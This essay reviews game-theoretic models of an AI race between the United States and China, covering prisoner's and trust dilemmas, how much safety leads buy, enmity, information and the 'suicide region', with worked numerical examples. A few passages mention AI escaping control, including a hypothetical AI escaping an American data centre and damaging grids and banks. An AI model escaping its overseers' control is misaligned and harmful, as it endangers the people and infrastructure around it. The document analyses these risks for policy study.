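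As long as coming first is better than coming second, hurrying is the better response to a hasty rival. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, hurrying is also the better response to a cautious rival, so it is a dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, mutual caution and mutual haste are both Nash equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of a trust dilemma.

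Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The better odds are then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. One country's payoffs for a small and a large cost are:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It hurries alone | 66 | 46 |
| It is cautious alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country gets 66 instead of 60 by hurrying against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 34 by hurrying against a hasty one. So both countries hurry and get 50 each, when they could each have had 60 by being cautious. When c is 30, hurrying against a cautious rival gets a country 46 instead of 60, so a country will be cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious too. Without that trust it will still hurry, because hurrying against a hasty rival gets it 30 instead of 14.

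Small disagreements about the risk of a rushed AGI can change the game, and nobody can estimate that risk to within one percentage point. The expected loss, c, is the chance of a disaster times the loss it would cause. If each country would lose 300 on this scale in a disaster, a 5 per cent chance of one makes c equal to 15 and the game a prisoner's dilemma, while a 6 per cent chance makes c equal to 18 and the game a trust dilemma.

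The rule also depends on the assumption that a second hasty country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this as something future work could change, and changing it can produce a different game. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10 if one hurries and by 30 if both do. A country facing a hasty rival now gets 34 by staying cautious and 30 by hurrying, while a country that hurries against a cautious rival still gets 66. Each country wants to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If the reductions are 30 and 50 instead, caution is better whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. The same is true if coming second is better than coming first, as it might be for a country that can cheaply copy the winner.

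### How much trust a cautious country needs

A country in a trust dilemma is never certain about its rival. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival being cautious. With the numbers above, hurrying gains 16 − c if the rival is cautious and 16 if it is not, so on average it gains 16 − qc. Caution is the better choice when q is greater than 16/c, or in general when

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

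Each country has to be about 53 per cent sure of the other if c is 30, 80 per cent sure if c is 20, and only 32 per cent sure if c is 50. If c is 10, the formula gives 160 per cent, so no amount of trust would be enough. The two games are therefore points on one scale of how much trust each side needs. A trust dilemma in which each side needs to be 95 per cent sure will probably end in a race, just as a prisoner's dilemma would.

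Even a very large cost does not remove the bad equilibrium. If c is 70, two hasty countries get −10 each, but a country that stays cautious while its rival hurries gets −26. So a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too, even though it expects a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a model of competing firms, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race even though they expect to lose by it.

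But the result that mutual haste always remains an equilibrium comes from the assumption that a second hasty country adds no danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a level start is not. If the risk is moderate, both are equilibria. If it is high, only restraint is, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

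The boundaries depend on how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), how fast its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development (g). The moderate zone covers disaster rates from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, or from 0.5 to 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. If they do, we should expect a trust dilemma at intermediate levels of danger, while at very high levels a state that understood the danger would slow down without needing to trust its rival.

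### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

People who want their country to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before arguing against it. The view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. In their payoffs, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, though only the order of the numbers matters. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the outcome there is mutual sabotage.

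A state may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, even if AGI might escape control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this is because states in a geopolitical contest care more about their relative capability than about absolute safety. Defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a later one. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter states that consider losing sovereignty worse.

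In the RAND model, this fear lowers B, the loser's payoff. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so that even the loser gains something from AGI. If the loser expects subjugation, B might be −100 instead of 20. The better odds are then worth 0.2 × 200, or 40, so a cost of 30 still leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. This argument is strong but incomplete. A government terrified of coming second has a reason to hurry even against a cautious rival, because that rival can still win.

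### Katzke and Futerman's argument for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who favour racing but argue for the opposite conclusion. They say the case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, requires two assumptions. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race creates three dangers.

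The first is war between great powers. A state that expects a rival's project to leave it defenceless has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres and their power consumption are hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Better protection against spies does not solve the problem either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

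The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would make it worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. For one state to gain such an advantage over all others, its AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Methods of control that worked on one generation of systems might then fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones.

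The third danger is to liberal democracy. If a country can use superintelligence to dominate others, the few people who control the technology can use it to dominate their own country. They might be the leaders of a company, a government project or part of the security services. An American victory could therefore destroy American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

If these dangers are large enough, a state would rather not build superintelligence as long as its rival doesn't either. That would make the race a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could still be tempted to build. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. With the same 10 per cent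 risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

The danger of war can reverse this. Suppose an American project also had a 20 per cent chance of provoking a war as bad as loss of control. The chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so building would carry a 28 per cent chance of disaster. Holding back, with its 20 per cent risk, would then be safer, and the United States would need to be only 72 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

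Katzke and Futerman claim that inspections of a treaty could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. That figure is low mainly because a state that holds back while its rival races gets only 1 point less than if it had raced too. If holding back alone led to subjugation, its payoff might be −100, and mutual racing, with an even chance of subjugation, might be worth −50. Mutual restraint would then be better than mutual racing by 60 points instead of 9, yet the confidence each state needed would rise to 86 per cent. The required confidence depends on how much a state loses by holding back alone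 compared with how much it loses by racing needlessly. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, holding back alone is about the worst outcome for a state. So Katzke and Futerman may well be right that the race is a trust dilemma and still be too optimistic about how easily states can reach mutual restraint.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The most doubtful assumption is that AGI would give a decisive military advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, a rival has less to fear and less reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman would reply that states then have no reason to race to superintelligence, but a state can race for a smaller prize. In the RAND model, suppose that A falls from 100 to 60 because AGI brings wealth but not domination, and that c falls to 5 because war and catastrophe are less likely. The better odds are worth 8, which is more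 than 5, so the countries are again in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against someone who wants AGI in order to dominate the world, but is much weaker against someone who wants it for growth and better weapons and accepts a small risk to get them.

They object only to racing to superintelligence, not to seeking a general lead in technology. This distinction was easier to make in 2024. The companies that sell AI to ordinary customers now use it to speed up their own AI research, so a government that supports its AI industry may also be supporting a race to superintelligence.

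In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the threat of war is as strong as Katzke and Futerman suggest. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they think political leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that a state might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very fast. The danger of war would then be greatest late in the race, when it is least useful as a reason not to start.

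The doubt about political leaders also affects the assumption that states are well informed. A leader who believes in neither the prize nor the danger won't race to superintelligence on purpose. A leader who believes in the prize but not the danger has a very low c, and is in a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, sounds more like the second. Some supporters of racing also want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves cite the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". A state with that aim gives up more by agreeing to hold back than a state that wants only to survive.

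The danger to democracy affects decision-makers' payoffs only if they expect to lose by it. Citizens have good reason to fear an extreme concentration of power, but a president or party secretary who expects to control the AI may not mind it. The Chinese Communist Party is not trying to preserve liberal democracy, but it might worry that the engineers or generals who ran a superintelligence project would become a rival centre of power. This version of the argument is probably the most likely to influence Beijing.

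Loss of control is the danger that would hurt the leaders of both countries, whoever won. But part of the argument about it applies only when both states race. Katzke and Futerman say that competition would push each state to move money from safety to capabilities. A state racing alone would be under less pressure and could stop for tests whenever it liked. To establish a trust dilemma, they have to show that racing is very dangerous even without a competitor. Their argument about the speed of improvement gives a reason to think so, since a self-improving AI would be hard to control in any country. But the case against racing alone is weaker than the case against a race between two states.

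### A pause and a careful race

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the danger of losing control on its own. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If a state builds it, there is some chance of a disaster in which everyone loses D, and otherwise the winner gains W. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of disaster is greater than W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

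One commenter objected that the benefit of winning could be as large as the harm from disaster, particularly for ageing leaders who hoped that superintelligence would let them live far longer. The threshold would then be 50 per cent. If the risk is very low and losing is not too bad, both states may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. For example, if W is 1, D is 9, the loser's payoff is 0 and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, each state's expected payoff is 0.31 if both race and 0 if both pause.

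In the RAND model, fear of losing can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but the threshold in the post does not depend on how bad it is to lose. The results differ because restraint is defined differently in the two models. When both countries are cautious in the RAND model, one of them still builds AGI, and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing. A country that dreads losing will want better odds. In the post, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that trusts its rival need not fear losing. This suggests that an agreement to stop altogether would be more stable than an agreement to proceed carefully, provided each side could be confident that the other had stopped.

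Fear of losing still affects how confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause. With the same payoffs and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a state should pause when it is at least 29 per cent sure that its rival will, if the loser suffers nothing. If losing is as bad as disaster, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. In both cases, a state does worse on average by racing than by pausing if its rival pauses, but pausing while the rival races does it much more harm in the second.

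Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), give a different argument that the race is a trust dilemma. They compare the United States and China to hunters who can catch a stag only together, where the stag stands for safety from dangerous mistakes and the gains from commerce. Both countries surely want those things. But they can trade and maintain crisis hotlines while racing to AGI, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would give up the race for these benefits.

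### When one state is ahead

The models so far treat the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to lead. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible, and its choice depends on four variables:

- the capability gap (Δ), which combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research and wealth;
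- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled AI (C), measured against a safe win, which is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty (σ), which makes it harder to predict the winner from the capability gap.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave outcomes such as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable number from that range, but the survey questions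 were about advanced AI in general. The 15 per cent in the model is meant to be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which could be larger or smaller.

Let r be the risk from racing and R the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. A state should pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))R − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)R − 1.

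The leader faces a smaller R than the laggard does, so a lower cost is enough to make it pause. Combining the two conditions for both states gives four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race (the name has nothing to do with pre-emptive attack). Trust is the trust dilemma, in which they may both race or both pause. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony both pause. With r at 0.15, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas assign these values of C to each world:

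| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If the states are level and catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, they are in a trust dilemma. If it is ten times as bad, each should pause even if the other races. The thresholds are not very sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk is 5 per cent instead of 15, level states enter the trust dilemma when catastrophe is 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times.

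In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the temptation to race peaks when one state is slightly ahead, although they say it peaks when the two are neck and neck. With these settings, the peak comes when the leader's advantage is about 0.13. The states will then race even if a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a win would be good. At that gap, the leader is not yet far enough ahead to pause safely, and the laggard is already far enough behind to gamble.

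Subversion is the most interesting world because it resembles the present more closely than a race between equals does. When the leader's advantage is 0.2, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. If C is 2, the laggard finds that gain worth the risk. The leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if it raced too, but it prefers to pause and accept a 62 per cent chance, because pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. Trust would not help, because the laggard wants to race even when it is sure that the leader has paused.

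Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The players were not governments and nobody's survival was at stake, so the result is better evidence of how people commonly react to losing than of what Beijing would do.

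A leader that pauses may also lose its lead more slowly than it fears, if the laggard has been learning from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, with both figures taken from a published scenario. In the model, these figures are consistent only if about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Distillation and espionage make such dependence plausible for China, though nobody has measured it.

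The model by Roussel and colleagues is more favourable to restraint than it looks, for two reasons. First, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no danger. The paper presents the choice as one about a moratorium on superintelligence, but in the formulas somebody always builds it. A "pause" in the model is therefore a slower and perfectly safe form of development, which no laboratory knows how to do. Second, one state's caution always reduces the danger, because catastrophe depends only on the winner's policy. In the RAND model, caution makes no difference if the other state is hasty. The real effect of one state's caution is probably somewhere between the two. A careful American laboratory lowers the risk from American AI, but it can't do much about a reckless Chinese laboratory unless it reaches AGI first and uses its AI to stop the other.

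If the winner's advantage, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, level states enter the trust dilemma at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6, so anything that gives the loser a share of the benefits makes restraint easier. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold by about as much. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always builds it in their model, so σ is better understood as luck. A state gains less from speed when luck has more influence on who wins.

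All of this depends on C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of it are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that people are more worried, but weak evidence about how the leaders of the two countries weigh a catastrophe against a victory, which is the sense of C that matters here. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more careful and calls it "a separate question" whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today.

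### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that the United States thinks c is 10 and China thinks it is 30. Hurrying is then the dominant strategy for the United States. China would prefer mutual caution, but if it knows the US estimate, it expects the United States to hurry and does the same. One government's low estimate is therefore enough to start the race, and so is a mistaken belief that the other side's estimate is low. Even if both governments privately put c at 30, China would hurry if it thought the United States put it at 10. Mutual caution therefore requires each government to be convinced of the danger and to know that the other is convinced too.

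*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a related doubt about whether a rival is rational or will race no matter what. If two firms each think it too likely that the other will never stop, they race until disaster strikes, even when both are willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Learning about a rival's decisions sooner does not always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. With still faster detection, the equilibrium returns.

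Adding more players makes trust harder. In the RAND example with c at 30, a country needs to be about 53 per cent sure that its rival will be cautious before it should be cautious too. As a rough guide, suppose it needs the same confidence that all its rivals will be cautious. If it is 80 per cent sure of each, it can be cautious when it faces only one. With three rivals who decide independently, the chance that all are cautious is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, which is too low, so the country should hurry. Splitting an industry among more firms may also shift a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The United States alone has several companies near the front.

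Finally, all these models give each country one set of payoffs, but the leaders who make the decisions have payoffs of their own. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also plays a second game at home, against the other party, with an election every four years. A leader may get the credit for a fast-growing AI industry during the current term, while much of the danger lies beyond it. If a leader ignores half of a loss of 30 because it would fall on a successor, the remaining 15 is just below the 16 gained by hurrying, so the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the country is in a trust dilemma. However, a politician who expected to lose an election over AI would have a reason to slow down that none of the tables include. In a Pew survey of February 2026, cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing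 too quickly and 2 per cent said that it was advancing too slowly.

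## Why competing states give up safety

In the RAND table, a country either keeps to a careful pace or hurries. Real developers can also choose something in between, such as testing a model for a month rather than a year or an afternoon. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much caution competition would lead them to give up. It was first released as a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

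In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

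### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety follows in five steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking more risk.
2. If the follower does this, its expected payoff is just under s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
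3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Undercutting the leader is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
5. The leader has no reason to take more risk than it needs to, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The leader can't do better by being more careful, because raising its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 would let the follower win and reduce the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.1.

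Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also show that the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. When enmity is 1, the follower takes no precautions. It still loses the race, so its own AI never harms anyone, but its willingness to be reckless forces the leader to take fewer precautions.

These numbers are easier to interpret as lengths of time. Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a developer six months. A lead of 0.2 is then about five weeks. At an enmity of 1, the leader needs to be six months ahead before complete safety is worth the delay, and at 0.5 it needs to be three months ahead. If precautions take only a few weeks in total, almost any lead is enough.

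The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a real race, both sides would test many risky systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, and find that both sides then take fewer. If neither side knows its own capability, enmity is 1, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each side takes half the precautions it would if only the winner's counted, unless safety was already at its maximum. Each side's precautions slow only that side, but it gets only part of the protection they provide.

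### Rivals, enmity and information

To compare different races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. If μ is 2, the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. They then consider teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With n teams, an ignorant team chooses safety of μ/(en), and a team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), in both cases up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

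| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger however much the teams know. Extra teams usually increase it, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill weighted heavily (μ = 6), the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

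More surprisingly, learning about a rival's progress is dangerous when it reveals a close race. In the first row, two teams with no information each have an even chance of winning. If one cut its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.05, but it would also lose 0.1 of its payoff in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team cuts its safety. Now suppose they learn that one of them leads by 0.2. The follower knows exactly how much risk would put it in front, and the leader, knowing this, cuts its own safety from 1 to 0.2. If they had learned that the gap was larger than 1, neither would have cut its safety.

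The last row shows that knowledge can also make the race safer. When enmity is low and skill matters less, a weak team takes more risks if it doesn't know how far ahead its rival is.

### Whether leaders know how far ahead they are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and find that openness about capabilities is then safer than secrecy unless small differences in performance nearly decide the race. In their main example, openness is safer if a team with a lead of 0.2, after safety is subtracted, wins less than about 77 per cent of the time. On tasks like METR's, AI has improved steadily enough to suggest that a lead matters a lot. But the last steps to AGI could depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, in which case luck would matter more.

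Governments have also been badly wrong about who was ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show that a state which privately believes it is behind will take risks to catch up. The case also shows that a state can race hard to catch a rival that is actually behind it.

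In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an error like that can raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. This happens when enmity is 1 and a leader that is 0.5 ahead thinks its lead is only 0.2, so it chooses safety of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Estimates of the American lead today range from about three to eight months. If full precautions took six months, a leader with an enmity of 1 would accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster with a three-month lead and none with an eight-month lead. The available estimates are much too rough for Washington to judge how careful it can be without losing its lead.

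Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She thinks the main danger lies in a long period when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. She worries that states will miscalculate and fight, while Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with accidents. Disclosing progress could make a war less likely and an accident more likely.

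Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing what it is doing. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to work out who can be beaten. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and respond. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This effect is probably the more important one for states that are trying to restrain each other, while the effect in *Racing to the Precipice* matters more for states that have given up trying.

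A long lead may not make everyone safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing for risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use the technology before it is safe unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The formula Δ/e leaves out the second case, in which a hostile state uses unsafe technology even though it is far behind.

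### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

One would expect a worse catastrophe to make states more careful. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it may make no difference to a state deciding whether to move first. (The paper has also circulated as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.) Two states each decide when to deploy AGI. Tan calls moving first "preemption", but it involves no attack on the rival. The model has five quantities:

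- V is the value of AGI.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- I is the cost of the investment.
- D is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe.
- S is the follower's share of the benefits, which is close to zero if the winner takes everything.

The state that deploys first expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

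The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Moving first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5 and S is 0. The value of AGI has to exceed these thresholds:

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| For moving first to be better than following | 20 | 20 |
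| For moving first to bring an expected gain | 120 | 220 |
| For a social planner to deploy | 220 | 420 |

The "suicide region" lies between the first threshold and the second. If V and D are both 100, a state expects to lose 10 by moving first and 50 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys an AGI that it would not have deployed alone. Doubling D lowers both payoffs by 50 and leaves the difference between them at 40. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, because states rush to deploy in the same situations but expect to lose by it in more of them.

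The social planner in the last row is an imaginary decision-maker who adds up the payoffs of both states and counts D twice. This is still a low standard of caution, because the planner ignores every other country. A planner who also counted the rest of humanity's losses would wait for an even higher value or a safer system.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where deterrence works because a state that holds back survives. Such a state can have peace by waiting, and it suffers the harm of nuclear war only if it chooses to start one. With the same numbers, a state would have reason to strike first only once the strike was worth 120, or 220 if the harm from war doubled.

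Although Tan's model is in continuous time, with V fluctuating randomly, its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. They show what a state would prefer at that moment, but don't predict when it would deploy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. If enough companies compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate".

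### What has to be true for the cost to cancel

Tan's subtraction depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting makes no one safer. Suppose instead that the rival would also take more time, and π would reach 0.8 before it deployed. With V still at 100, a state that waits and comes second expects to lose 20 if D is 100, and 40 if D is 200. If it deploys immediately, it expects to lose 10 if D is 100, and 60 if D is 200. So the state moves first if D is 100 and waits if D is 200. The harm from a catastrophe therefore affects the decision again, and waiting becomes the better choice once D passes about 133.

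The same is true of the RAND model, where the harm drops out of the calculation only when the rival is already hurrying. The main question about Tan's result is therefore whether a rival would respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show how strong this response can be when each firm can immediately see the other stop. In one of their examples, two firms that split the market evenly whatever happens would stop when the risk of disaster reached 0.3 per unit of time. If their shares depend on who is ahead, competition may keep them going until the risk reaches 0.8. They go no further, because by then each fears disaster enough to stop, knowing that the other will stop too.

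Each state must also think the other is as careful as itself. If a state believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's, the harm from a catastrophe matters again, as a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With the earlier numbers, suppose a state gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 per cent. The value at which it moves first falls from 20 to 10 if D is 100, and to zero if D is 200. The more a state feared catastrophe, the harder it would then race. Both governments could reason this way about each other, though at most one would be right. If a state thought its rival was more careful, D would become a reason to let the rival win, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing taking that view.

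The last assumption is that a state suffers the same loss whoever causes the disaster. For human extinction this is nearly true. A leader might feel worse about causing it than about failing to prevent it, but everyone would be equally dead. Smaller disasters are different. An AI that escaped from an American data centre might well do its first damage to American power grids and banks, and American voters would know whom to blame. If causing a disaster costs a state 50 more than suffering one that its rival caused, the threshold for moving first rises from 20 to 70. (Tan uses the same effect to argue for making developers liable.)

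States may also care about survival in a way that neither model captures well. An enmity of 1 means that living under a rival's safe AGI is as bad as a catastrophe. Few people would agree with that if the catastrophe were extinction. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power can survive its rival's AGI, the loser would also keep its independence. With an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. So unless losing would end their country, governments that talk as though it would are increasing the danger.

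Tan is pessimistic about "warning shots", accidents serious enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. A warning shot might persuade governments that D is larger than they thought, which wouldn't slow the race and could speed it up through the saviour premium. But it could also slow the race by persuading governments that their systems are less likely to work. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25 for both states, the threshold for moving first would double to 40, since a state gains nothing from winning with an AI that fails.

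Tan's result therefore holds for a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. That could describe the last weeks of a close race, but it is a poor description of the years before, when each state can still influence what the other does.

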